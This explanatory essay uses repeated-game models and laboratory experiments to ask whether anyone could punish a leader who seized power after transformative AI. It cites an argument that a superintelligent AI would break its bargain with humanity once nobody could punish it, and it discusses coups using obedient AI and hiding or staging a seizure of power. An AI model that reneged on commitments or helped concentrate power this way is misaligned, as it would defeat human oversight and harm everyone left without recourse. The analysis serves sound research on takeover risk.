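# Whether anyone could still punish a leader who seized power after transformative AI

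## The final-period argument and what it needs

People keep their promises partly out of conscience and partly because those they wrong can punish them later. A cheated customer can go elsewhere, a betrayed ally can change sides, and a court can order damages. Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some writers argue that it removes the fear of punishment for whoever gets furthest ahead, because the winner will never need anyone's goodwill again. In game theory terms, the winner will have reached a final period, the last round of a relationship, after which no one can reward or punish what either side did in it.

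Suppose the head of a leading AI company promises that once the company has systems that outthink any person, an independent board will decide how to use them, rivals will get access on fair terms, and the elected government will keep final authority. The head more or less means it. A year later, the company's internal results are far better than anyone outside knows, and the head comes to believe that within months no regulator will be able to shut the company down, no competitor will be able to catch up, and no army will be able to threaten it. It now looks to the head as if no one could punish a broken promise. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tells a story along these lines in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* and calls such an outcome "all-too-plausible".

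The argument then depends on how much the fear of later punishment was restraining the leader, and on whether the leader is right that no one could still punish them.

### Why the future keeps people honest

Game theorists study broken bargains with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides each choose to cooperate or defect. In the company's case, cooperating means honouring the agreement to share power, and defecting means breaking it for one's own gain. A common set of payoffs follows, with the leader's payoff first in each pair.

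| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Leader defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Textbooks label the four numbers T = 5 (the temptation to defect against someone who cooperates), R = 3 (the reward for cooperating together), P = 1 (the punishment when both defect) and S = 0 (the sucker's payoff). In a single round, defecting pays better whatever the other side does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. So both defect and get 1 each, when cooperating would have given them 3 each.

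Repetition can make the bargain hold, because each side can base its later moves on what the other did earlier. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* works through these same payoffs with two construction firms that keep bidding against each other for city contracts. One rule they can follow is permanent punishment, which means cooperating until the other side defects and then defecting for ever. Whether the threat works depends on how much the firms value future payoffs, which game theorists express as a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now. The discount factor can also be read as the chance that there will be a next round, in which case the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

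Against a partner who plays this rule, a leader who always cooperates collects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A leader who defects at once collects 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. The general condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Cooperating brings 3 a round. Defecting brings an average of 4 a round when δ is 1/4, so the bargain fails, but only 2 when δ is 3/4, so the bargain holds. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) had made the same point without numbers: where no outsider enforces a deal, a party walks away if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected value of carrying on.

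Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. However patient the two sides are, defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, because neither gains by changing course alone. The threshold also depends on the payoffs, which matters here because control of the world is presumably worth more than five-thirds of a fair share in it. With T at 100 instead of 5, δ has to reach about 0.98. A weaker punishment also raises the threshold. If the partner can push the defector's payoff down only to 2, the threshold is two-thirds. If the partner can push it down only to 3, a leader who discounts the future at all has no selfish reason to cooperate.

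All of this assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, describes what happens when everyone knows. In the last of twenty rounds, neither side has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect, whatever came before. Both know this in round 19, so they have no reason to behave well then and defect in that round too. The same reasoning applies to round 18 and every earlier round, so fully rational players who all know the end date never cooperate.

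Uncertainty about the end date does not always preserve cooperation. Rasmusen distinguishes a game that is sure to end by some deadline, though no one knows exactly when, from one with a constant chance of ending after each round. With a deadline, the maximum time remaining shrinks to zero and cooperation unravels as before. With a constant chance, the game looks the same after a thousand rounds as it did at the start, and the 0.5 threshold still applies. A company head who thinks AI might someday put the winner beyond punishment is closer to the constant-chance game, though that model leaves out the possibility that a player's own move ends the game. By this logic, a head who is certain it will happen within ten years has a reason to start defecting today. Real people rarely reason backward so consistently, and Rasmusen notes that the most successful repair of the theory drops the assumption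 that each side knows everything about the other.

### The claim that AI ends the game

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, states the final-period argument most plainly, though about an AI rather than a human leader. It considers a deal in which humanity lets a young AI grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, in return for a share of what it later produces. The article predicts that the AI would renege because by then nobody could punish it. It acknowledges the usual fix for last-round betrayal, which is to make the number of rounds random so that no one knows which is last. But it argues that the end is sometimes obvious, "as when one party to a deal gains enough supremacy to betray the other", and gives the example of European powers that drove Native Americans off land promised by treaty.

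The reasoning also applies to human leaders, and it is much older than AI. Telser (2009) opens *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler need not keep faith "when the reasons which made him bind himself no longer exist". *If Anyone Builds It* concedes one difference, which is that humans often honour bargains no one could enforce, whether from instinct or because their culture prizes honour. The head of a company who no longer feared punishment might therefore still keep a bargain, but conscience would have to hold them to it without the fear that used to reinforce it.

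*AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note from Forethought, describes one way a single project could become supreme. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. If AGI speeds up AI research enough, the first project to build it might reach superintelligence soon afterwards, automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and keep everyone else from building the same thing. Forethought calls this speculative and says the project would get that far "unless quickly checked by other actors".

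The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for such a lead in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as a lead, in technology and other respects, large enough to let its holder "achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses his definition word for word. The definition covers what the holder could do, so a holder might still decline to dominate anyone, or might hesitate long enough for others to act.

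If the holder does not hesitate, the outcome is unipolar, meaning that one actor ends up in control. In a multipolar outcome, several actors keep enough power to constrain one another. The philosopher Goldstein draws the same contrast by counting superintelligences. To judge whether promises will be kept, it makes more sense to count the actors who command them, because if ten superintelligences all obey one person, that person answers to no one.

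The reply to the final-period argument is that a final period exists only in the unipolar case. If power stays shared, the leader still needs suppliers, customers and allies, and still has enemies. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy from inside or outside. In a world of many states, he writes, a state that goes bad faces competitors who may overtake it, neighbours who may invade or intervene, and citizens who may leave or take inspiration from better societies abroad. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. An ordinary tyrant also has to think about the next regime, but Bostrom thinks a singleton might be stable for ever, given good enough surveillance, which would make the period final rather than merely long.

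As stated, though, the reply is too strong. The arithmetic above shows that punishment stops deterring a leader once it would leave them no worse off than cooperation, and that could happen while many other actors remain. A unipolar world also need not be controlled by one person. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as a singleton, and its president could still lose an election.

### What the survivors would have to do

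A sanctioning partner is anyone who deals with the leader and can punish the leader for defecting, such as a rival developer, a state, a court, an employee, a customer, or a voter. The reply works only if such partners survive the leader's bid for power, learn of it, can still hurt the leader, and are willing to do so.

Survival means remaining an independent actor. A rival that has sold itself to the leader and a court that the leader has packed both still exist, but neither will punish the leader.

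Detecting the defection is a separate problem, because a leader who breaks this kind of promise has every reason to hide it. The longer the defection stays hidden, the more patient a leader has to be for keeping the promise to be the better choice. If partners need ten rounds to notice, the defector collects 5 ten times before the punishment starts, and with the payoffs used here the threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.93.

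Whether partners can still hurt the leader depends on the kind of power the leader has, because economic dominance does not guarantee safety from force. In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace's (2014) online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage, the AI researcher Paul Christiano commented that an economically dominant firm seemed more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with seizing everyone else's. He made an exception for a rapid and unexpected jump in capabilities, which is the case the final-period argument is about.

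Partners must also be willing to punish the leader, and punishing someone usually hurts the punisher too. In Rasmusen's account of endlessly repeated games, players carry out such punishments because they have a long future of their own to protect. Without that future, the wronged party may do better to let the matter drop. A partner who believes the leader has already won has little to gain from a fight and perhaps a lot to gain from making terms early. So a widely held belief that the final period has come could help bring it about, even if the partners, acting together, still had the means to resist.

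Punishment requires all four conditions to hold at once. Let q be the probability that punishment follows a defection, and suppose that an unpunished defector keeps collecting 5 a round. Defecting then brings an average of 5 − 4δq, so the leader has reason to cooperate only if δ times q is at least 0.5. If each requirement has an 80 per cent chance of being met, given that the ones before it are met, q is about 0.41. That is too low to restrain even a leader who cares about the distant future as much as the present. At 90 per cent each, q is about 0.66 and a δ of 0.76 is enough. The percentages are made up, but they illustrate how moderate doubts about each requirement can make it seriously doubtful that all four will be met.

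Moreover, q restrains the leader only through the leader's own estimate of it. A company head who wrongly believes that no one can retaliate will break the promise as readily as one who is right. Others may still punish the company head, perhaps violently, but only as a remedy after the promise has been broken.

### Shared among whom?

"Power stays shared" can mean shared among states, among companies, or among the people and institutions within one country, and it can be true in one of these senses but not another. The possible punishers differ in each case.

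Among states, the partners are other governments. Forethought's note on world government suggests that they could threaten war, or withhold parts essential to chip factories, until the leading country handed over its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

A company's partners are rival developers and everyone who can take their business or labour to one of them. A monopoly would remove most of the pressure from these partners, but the monopolist would still be subject to a government. Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to end up ruling the world because its government starts with far more force, can monitor it, and can take it over.

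Within one country, the partners are boards, courts, legislatures, officials, soldiers and voters. The same note is less reassuring at this level. A chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or start ignoring it once the AI systems obey only the chief executive. A head of government might attempt a coup using obedient AI in place of the people whose cooperation a coup normally needs.

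A world of several great powers may therefore contain a country that one person has captured. Its citizens would be living in something close to a final period, because no one at home could punish the ruler. Foreign governments could still punish the ruler for wrongs against their own countries, but it is much less clear whether they would do so for wrongs against the ruler's own people.

Who holds power within a country can also affect competition between countries. In its piece on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Forethought argues that a leading state would struggle to do so while its own firms compete to sell their technology abroad, since other countries would copy what they bought. A small group that had seized the state, with obedient AI running the government and much of the economy, could forbid those sales.

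## Game theory when one player may be able to end the game

The head of a company who is thinking of breaking a promise to share power will rarely be sure of getting away with it. More likely they think the attempt has some chance of putting them beyond punishment and some chance of ending in prison. The earlier payoffs need only a small extension to cover this. A leader who keeps the bargain still collects R = 3 in every round. A leader who breaks it collects T = 5 in the first round. After that, with probability s, the attempt succeeds and the leader collects a payoff W in every later round for good. With probability 1 − s it fails, and the partners hold the leader down to P = 1 for good. (In the earlier notation, where q was the probability of punishment, s is 1 − q.)

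Keeping the bargain is worth R/(1 − δ), as before, but breaking it is now worth

T + δ[(1 − s)P + sW]/(1 − δ).

Setting the two equal and solving for s gives the chance of success above which a selfish leader does better by defecting:

s* = [R − (1 − δ)T − δP] / [δ(W − P)].

### How good the odds have to be

If a leader who wins keeps collecting 5 a round, W is 5 and the formula gives the earlier result, that the bargain holds only if δ times the probability of punishment is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, the leader therefore does better by defecting once s exceeds 0.44. As δ approaches 1, that threshold rises only to 0.5, because the first-round gain from defecting stops mattering and the leader is choosing between 3 a round for ever and a gamble on either 1 or 5 a round for ever. More patience gives future rounds more weight under both options, so it cannot restrain a leader who puts the chance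 of winning at 60 per cent.

The value of winning matters more. If AI makes everyone rich enough, ruling the world might add very little to a fair share of it. Suppose W is only 3.2. With δ at 0.9, the numerator of the formula is 3 − 0.5 − 0.9 = 1.6 and the denominator is 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98, so the leader gains by defecting only if s exceeds about 0.81. If abundance also cuts the first-round temptation to 3.2, the threshold is about 0.90. Abundance would therefore restrain a leader who wants the sort of thing wealth can buy. Someone who wants to be obeyed, or to decide how everyone else will live, cannot get that from a fair share, however large. For that person W might be more like 100, and a 2 per cent chance of success would be enough to make defection worthwhile.

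The leader's choice also depends on how much the leader loses after a failed attempt. If partners survive but can barely hurt the leader, so that P is 2.8, the leader does better by defecting at δ = 0.9 even when s is zero. Punishment is then certain, but it is too mild to outweigh the first-round gain.

| Payoff after success and after failure | Threshold at δ = 0.9 | Threshold as δ approaches 1 |
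|---|---|---|
| W = 5, P = 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| W = 3.2, P = 1 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| W = 100, P = 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| W = 5, P = 2.8 | below 0 | 0.09 |

Near-total control is enough to end restraint if the leader values it more than a fair share. But restraint can fail long before that point, either because the prize is large enough to justify a small chance of success or because the surviving partners are weak. Harsher punishment raises the threshold. With W at 100 and P at −100, a punishment that might represent death or life in prison, the threshold at δ = 0.9 is back up to 0.51.

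A leader whose odds are improving also has a reason to wait. Suppose W = 5, δ = 0.9, and s is 0.5 this year but will be 0.9 next year. Defecting now is worth an average of 3.2 a round, slightly more than keeping the bargain for ever. Keeping it for one more year and then defecting is worth about 4.5. A leader's good behaviour while the odds were still improving is therefore only weak evidence that the leader will keep the bargain later.

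### When conduct decides how long the game lasts

So far, the leader has made a single attempt with fixed odds. In *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, Luo (2025) studies games in which every player's actions affect the odds in each round. A long-lived player, such as a government or a dominant firm, faces a succession of short-lived opponents. The survival probability f(a, c), the chance that the game continues, depends on the opponents' actions, a, and the long-lived player's action, c. With probability 1 − f(a, c), the long-lived player leaves the game permanently and gets nothing from then on. Luo does not discount later rounds, so the long-lived player values them as much as the current one.

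Economists have long argued that patience makes a reputation worth building. A monopolist might start a price war against every new competitor, at a loss, to convince potential competitors that it always will. The losses come early and the benefits of deterring competition last for a long time, so a patient enough firm should be willing to accept the losses. But the firm benefits only if it survives. If a price war leaves it with a 30 per cent chance of survival, all later profits must be weighted by 30 per cent, however patient the owners are. The shadow of the future, meaning how much expected later dealings influence someone's actions now, depends here on what the players do as well as on their patience.

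In Luo's version of the monopolist's problem, the firm earns 2 in a round when nobody enters its market. If a competitor enters, the firm earns 0 by fighting and 1 by accommodating. Luo leaves the survival probabilities as symbols, so the ones used here are only illustrative. Suppose the firm has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each round without entry. A future without competitors is then worth 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 18. If the firm has a 30 per cent chance of surviving a fight that would scare off all later entrants, fighting is worth 0.3 × 18 = 5.4. Accommodating every entrant, with a 50 per cent chance of surviving each round, is worth only 1, so the firm should fight. But if its chance of surviving the fight is 5 per cent, fighting is worth only 0.9, and even a perfectly patient firm should accommodate.

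Two conditions together restore the value of reputation. One is that keeping up the reputation must be worth it once the risk of exit is taken into account. Writing c* for the action that the player wants a reputation for, and 0 for the tempting alternative, Luo requires that

f(a, c*)[v(a, c*) + V*] > f(a, 0)[v(a, 0) + V₀]

for every reply a that opponents might sensibly make. Here v is the payoff in the current round if the player survives it, V* is the value of a future with the reputation intact, and V₀ is the value of a future without it. The other condition concerns the opponents, who must act the same way whenever they hold the same beliefs about what kind of player they face. That excludes odd equilibria in which opponents later reward the player for having thrown the reputation away. When both conditions hold, the player keeps to c* from the first round, and no other equilibrium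 of this type exists. Without the condition on beliefs, Luo constructs games in which a good reputation could be worth as much as one likes and the player still ends up with almost nothing.

The analogy with a leader who seizes power is limited because the long-lived player in Luo's model wants to avoid the end of the game, which brings a payoff of zero, while a leader would want to end the game by winning total control. If the inequality above included a reward for ending the game, the player might choose the tempting action because it ends the game. The opponents in Luo's model also think only about the current round and see everything the long-lived player has done, whereas rival states and companies plan ahead and a leader would try to hide a defection from them.

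The model applies better to the people who would have to punish the leader. A rival that wants a reputation for retaliating against broken promises is in much the same position as the monopolist. If retaliating would probably destroy the rival, the rival has little reason to build a reputation it is unlikely to survive to use.

### When a longer future makes fighting more attractive

In the standard repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who care more about the future are more likely to cooperate. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that caring about the future can also make them fight. If doing better than an opponent today helps a player do better tomorrow, the rewards of victory compound, and settling peacefully means giving up the chance of a permanent advantage.

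*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) presents a simple model in which two identical sides compete for the same prize in every round and pay for arms to protect their bargaining position. They can share the prize or fight over it. Fighting destroys part of that round's prize, but the loser can never raise the means to fight again, so the winner gets the whole prize from then on and no longer needs arms.

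Suppose the prize is 100 a round, each side spends 10 a round on arms, and a fight destroys half of one round's prize. Sharing gives each side 50 − 10 = 40 a round. Fighting gives each side an expected 25 − 10 = 15 in the current round, then an even chance of 100 in every later round, which is worth 50 a round. So a fight gives each side 25 less now and 10 more in every later round. At δ = 0.5 those later gains are worth 10 in total, so both sides prefer to share. At δ = 0.9 they are worth 90, so both prefer to fight. Both sides switch from sharing to fighting at a δ of about 0.71.

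McBride and Skaperdas, who also tested the prediction in a laboratory, see no contradiction with the standard theory. Threats of later punishment keep the peace only if the wronged side survives to carry them out, and in their model the loser is eliminated.

In the extended prisoner's dilemma, patience can help or hurt restraint, depending on whether defection brings a gain or a loss at the start. A quiet breach of promise brings an immediate gain, so T is 5 and patience helps restraint. An open bid for power may be disruptive at first and bring gains only later. Suppose T is 0, W is 5 and s is 0.6. The rounds after a defection are then worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4 each on average, while the bargain offers 3 a round. Once the bad first round is included, defection averages 1.7 a round for a leader with a δ of 0.5, who therefore keeps the bargain, and 3.23 for a leader with a δ of 0.95, who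 defects.

This result gives reason to doubt that far-sighted leaders will be safer. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that people in ethnic and religious conflicts often value the future highly because they identify with their group's future or with salvation, which makes settlements harder to reach. A company head who sincerely cares about the next thousand years might be dangerous for the same reason.

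Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is always some bargain that both would prefer to fighting, but they may be unable to commit to it. In Powell's model, two sides divide a pie in each round. Either can use force to lock in an expected share of all future pies, but doing so destroys some of what there is to divide. A side that is growing stronger would like to secure peace by promising the other a generous share later. Once it is strong, though, it will want to break that promise, and the other side can foresee this.

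Suppose that a war would destroy a fifth of every pie, and that the declining side would win with probability 0.6 today but 0.2 from the next round on. If it fights now, it gets an average of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of a pie per round. The best peaceful offer it can believe is the whole pie today and 0.36 of the pie in each later round, because after the shift the rising side could get 0.64 by force and would accept no less. With a discount factor of δ = 0.5, the declining side averages 0.68 from peace, which is more than 0.48, so it accepts the offer. At δ = 0.9 it averages about 0.42 from peace, which is less than 0.48, so it attacks now.

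Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when power shifts in one round by more than the surplus that peace creates. In this example, very patient sides would fight over any shift of more than 25 percentage points. The side that expects betrayal strikes first. If rivals think an AI developer or a leading state will soon be able to break its word safely, even its sincere promises may not reassure them, and they have a reason to sabotage or attack it to stop its lead from becoming decisive.

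McBride and Skaperdas point out that models of this kind depend on a limit to how much one side can pay the other in a single round. If the rising side could borrow against its future and hand over a large enough sum at the start, the two sides could avoid war. A leading AI company might try something like this by giving rivals shares in itself now, but the shares would reassure them only if courts could still enforce shareholders' rights after the company's rise.

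A permanent victory can look attractive even when the balance of power is stable. Powell also considers two evenly matched states that can deter each other for as long as both keep arming. Suppose each spends 10 per cent of their combined resources on arms, and a war would destroy 15 per cent. War then gives each side an even chance of winning the remaining 85 per cent, worth an average of 42.5 per cent a round, while armed peace leaves each with 40. President Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

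A ruler can have more reason to go to war than the country does. In another of Powell's models, the faction in power chooses between fighting another country and accepting a settlement with it, and victory improves the faction's chances of staying in power. Suppose victory would raise those chances from 50 to 90 per cent, the country has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. If the faction out of power can count on 40 per cent of the country's resources, there is a settlement that both the rulers and the other country prefer to war. No such settlement exists if that share falls to 10 per cent, because losing office would then be much worse for the rulers. Obedient AI that let rulers ignore the rest of the population might therefore also make them more willing to fight abroad.

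All these models contain only two countries or two armed sides, which favours the final-period argument because nobody is left to punish the winner. In a world with several powers, a leader who beats one rival may emerge weaker and face the others. The models do explain why a leader would accept heavy losses to eliminate every partner who could punish them, if that were possible.

### Would the partners actually punish?

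In the original payoff table, a partner gains by permanently punishing a leader who has defected, because retaliating brings the partner 1 a round and continuing to cooperate brings 0. The payoffs might be different against a powerful leader. If submitting brings the partner 2 a round and fighting brings 1, the partner loses by fighting and will punish the leader only if that is likely to restore better terms later.

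When a leading state has many partners, each may also be tempted to let the others punish it. Suppose ten countries are deciding whether to cut off the leading state, and any seven of them together could force it to restore the old bargain. Joining lowers a country's payoff by 1, while the restored bargain raises every country's payoff by 5, whether or not it joined. A country that expects seven others to join does better by staying out, because the effort will succeed without it. If it expects only three others to join, it should also stay out, because the effort will fail anyway. It has a reason to join only if it expects exactly six others to, since its own participation would then decide the outcome.

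Luo's model of dissidents facing an authoritarian government focuses on the fear of acting alone. The government's strength, θ, is the largest fraction of the population whose uprising it can withstand, and each dissident has a slightly noisy estimate of θ. Joining a successful revolt has a payoff of 1, and joining a failed one has a payoff of −c, where c is a punishment the government chooses. A dissident who considers every turnout equally likely expects the revolt to succeed with probability 1 − θ, so joining breaks even when 1 − θ = θc, or θ = 1/(1 + c). When the noise is small and the government's strength varies little, a government whose average strength is above that level almost always survives, and one below it falls almost at once.

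A government that can withstand a revolt by 30 per cent of the population falls if failed rebels lose as much as successful ones gain, because the break-even level is then 50 per cent. If the government can make failed rebels lose three times as much, the level drops to 25 per cent and it is safe. In the model, severe punishment is expensive, which limits how far the government will go. AI surveillance and automated enforcement could make it cheaper. Real dissidents are often tempted to let others take the risk, which makes the threat of revolt weaker than Luo's model suggests, because dissidents in the model gain from a successful revolt only if they join it.

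A leader can also avoid giving partners a moment to act. Powell discusses a result by the political scientist James Fearon about bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as strategic territory. In Fearon's model, the weaker side never fights as long as small concessions shift power only slightly, even though each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. The stronger side makes a series of demands, each leaving the weaker side indifferent between fighting and conceding. War becomes possible when a concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, causes a sudden jump in power. A leader who expects opposition therefore has good reason to take control in small steps, or to hide any large ones.

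People sometimes stop conceding. On Powell's reading of the 1930s, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying Hitler while they were unsure what he wanted. Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. Both countries were eventually willing to punish Germany, but by then it had taken Austria and Czechoslovakia.

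Partners who start to punish may not keep it up. Both sides would be better off returning to 3 a round than staying at 1, so they will be under pressure to forgive. A leader who expects early forgiveness has less to fear. Suppose partners punish for a set number of rounds and then restore the original bargain for good. With δ at 0.9 and no chance of the attempt succeeding, two rounds are enough to deter a defection. If the attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success and W is 5, deterrence takes five rounds. At 40 per cent it takes 19, and partners would have to keep punishing for nearly all of them.

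Trade with a country that leads in AI could make punishment very hard. Forethought expects large gains from combining the leading country's AI labour with the workers, factories and raw materials of other countries. In its example, American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to use existing German factories to build better robots. A country that refused to deal with the American firms would give up those gains while other countries enjoyed them.

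Whether customers would punish an AI company depends largely on how many sellers there are. Forethought thinks that if several AI companies compete, their German customers might capture most of the gains from trade. Those customers could also switch away from a company that had broken its promises, and would lose little by doing so. Rival sellers would profit from the punishment, which removes much of the temptation to leave it to someone else. If there were only one seller, a customer could punish it only by giving up AI labour altogether. A monopolist's high prices would make that sacrifice smaller at first, but probably not after the customer had reorganised its factories around the technology.

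### The fear of being next

A leader usually needs allies, and those allies have reason to hesitate. Forethought considers this objection to its argument that a country or trading bloc could outgrow everyone else. Imagine 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If a majority can trade among themselves and leave the rest behind, 51 of them could exclude the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could exclude the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone invited to join the first 51 can see that they might be excluded next, and might prefer a rule that nobody excludes anybody.

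How much this restrains them depends on how much they value getting more than a fair share. If each round of exclusion leaves the smallest possible majority, 51 shrinks to 26, then 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2, each with half of everything. A member of the original 51 with no special advantage has a 2 in 51 chance of being one of those two, so their expected share is 1/51. That is nearly twice the 1/100 they started with, so someone who cares only about their expected share should join. On the earlier payoff scale, suppose a fair share is worth 3 and exclusion is worth 1. Joining is then worth about 1.1, far less than the fair share, if having half the world is worth only 3.2, but about 4.9 if having half the world is worth 100.

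The fear of being excluded later also doesn't protect everyone, even among people who refuse to run any risk of it. Two equal parties are stable because neither outweighs the other, so in a group of three, any two can safely exclude the third. Four are stable because it takes three to exclude one, and each of the three would know that one of them was next. Groups of five, six or seven can safely shrink to four, while eight is stable again. By the same pattern, a group of 100 shrinks to 64 before anyone is afraid to go further, so fear of the precedent doesn't protect the other 36. A world with three equal leading powers would be in an especially bad position.

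Forethought gives four reasons why the fear of setting a precedent might not stop a coalition from forming. People might take the risk, as coup plotters do even though they show others that a government can be overthrown. A coalition united by an ideology, such as democracy, might reasonably expect that no part of it will later unite around an equally strong cause that excludes the rest. If the coalition is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. Finally, members might use AI to make binding promises never to split again.

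Forethought finds the points about ideology and government the most convincing. The point about government holds only while citizens can trust whoever runs it. A government strong enough to prevent any faction from breaking away may also be strong enough to exclude its own supporters, who would have to consider that risk before helping it win. The point about binding promises also applies beyond the coalition. If AI could bind 51 parties to a promise, it could presumably bind all 100, including the leader, and the parties would no longer have to rely on the threat of later punishment.

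## Laboratory experiments on contests whose winner gains lasting power

People should be more willing to fight for a permanent victory if they expect more rounds. McBride and Skaperdas tested this prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer paired the students, and each chose either "split" or "flip". If both split, they shared 100 points equally in every round and each paid 30 points a round, which represented the cost of arms. If either flipped, the computer picked the winner at random. The fight destroyed 30 points in the first round, but from then on the winner collected the full 100 points a round without paying for arms, and the loser got nothing.

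Students knew whether the chance of a match continuing after each round was 0, 0.5 or 0.75. With these payoffs, fighting earns more on average whenever that chance is above one-third.

| Chance of another round | Average points if both split | Average points from a fight | Students who chose to fight | Pairs that settled peacefully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
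| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

McBride and Skaperdas took the three probabilities from an earlier experiment by the economist Dal Bó, who found the opposite effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where people cooperated more when they were more likely to meet again. In that game, a player who is betrayed stays in the game and can retaliate.

When the chance was 0.75, a third of the students still chose to split, although a fight was worth almost twice as much on average. Some may have disliked the risk or the unequal outcome, and others may have misunderstood the game. But their choice prevented few fights, because either side could start one. The same problem would arise if several company heads could each try to seize power. If five of them each independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five would hold back would be 59 per cent.

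The result also depends on how much the two students spent on arms while at peace, which was 60 of every 100 points between them. McBride and Skaperdas put average military spending in 2007 at around 2.5 per cent of GDP. If each student had spent 2.5 points on arms instead of 30, the break-even chance would have been about 0.86, and both should have split in every version of the game. The comparison is loose, since countries rarely fight over their whole economies, but it suggests that the experiment made permanent victory unusually attractive.

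Making the fight more destructive would have mattered less. Even if fighting had destroyed all 100 points in the first round, it would still have been worth 120 points at a 0.75 chance, compared with 80 for splitting. That might change if damage grew with the size of the arsenals. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on this experiment, argues that cooperation is more likely in that case.

The students also made only one choice per match. If both split in the first round, they stayed at peace until the match ended. Nobody could agree to share and then break the agreement after gaining an advantage, which is the kind of betrayal the final-period argument is mostly about.

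### Fighting before the other side gets stronger

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) studied people who could see that their bargaining position was about to get worse. Pairs of students divided a resource worth 1 in each round. One student proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. A rejection started a war, which cost each student 0.2 and gave the winner the whole resource in every later round. The proposer had a 30 per cent chance of winning a war in the first round and a 70 per cent chance from the second round on. For half of the 72 students, the chance that the game would continue after each round was 30 per cent, and for the other half it was 70 per cent.

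At 0.7, theory predicts war because fighting at once is worth an average of 2.13 to the responder, more than any peaceful offer. Even if the proposer gives up the whole resource in the first round, peace is worth only 1.56, because the stronger proposer will later offer only 0.24 a round. At 0.3, the later rounds matter much less. Fighting is worth 0.8, and a first offer of about 0.73 is enough to prevent it.

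Students played everyone else in their session once, then played everyone again. The first time, the probability of further rounds made almost no difference to how often they rejected first-round offers (54 per cent when the probability was 0.7 and 55 per cent when it was 0.3). The second time, the rates were 63 and 51 per cent, a gap that could still be due to chance. The difference was much clearer for offers of 0.7 or more, which students rejected 61 per cent of the time when further rounds were more likely and 35 per cent when they were less likely.

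Many pairs went to war even when they could have avoided it. With a 0.3 chance of continuing, the average first-round offer in the second set of pairings was 0.63, below the 0.73 needed for peace. A leading AI company that tried to buy off its rivals might also offer too little.

The student who started a war in this experiment was in the position of a rival who fears the leader's growing power, so the results are better evidence about preventive attacks than about the leader's own restraint. They suggest that a rival might attack while it still could, which ought to worry a leader. But the students knew exactly when power would shift and by how much, which a real rival would have to guess.

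### Punishers who are weak or afraid

In both of these contests, nobody is left who can threaten the winner. Public-goods experiments are closer to a world of shared power, because everyone stays in the game and can punish the others. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), students played in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so contributing one left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off and gave the other three a total of 1.2. If everyone contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

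Students could pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing what the others had contributed. They usually punish people who contribute little, which raises contributions. Nikiforakis added a further stage in which students who had been punished learned who had done it and could punish that person in return. In the main sessions, 36 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, played ten rounds each way, with new groups every round. They punished one another 136 times, and a quarter of those punishments led to retaliation. More than half of the retaliation was as heavy as the original punishment, and another 13 per cent was heavier.

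In the last round, students contributed an average of 3.1 tokens when those who were punished could retaliate, and 1.8 when nobody could punish. In a separate session, where 12 students could punish without risking retaliation, the last-round average was 9.3. The averages over all ten rounds are less reliable. Nikiforakis reports that punishment with retaliation raised contributions by 5 per cent, but the session averages give a rise of about 40 per cent, not far below the 51 per cent in the session without retaliation.

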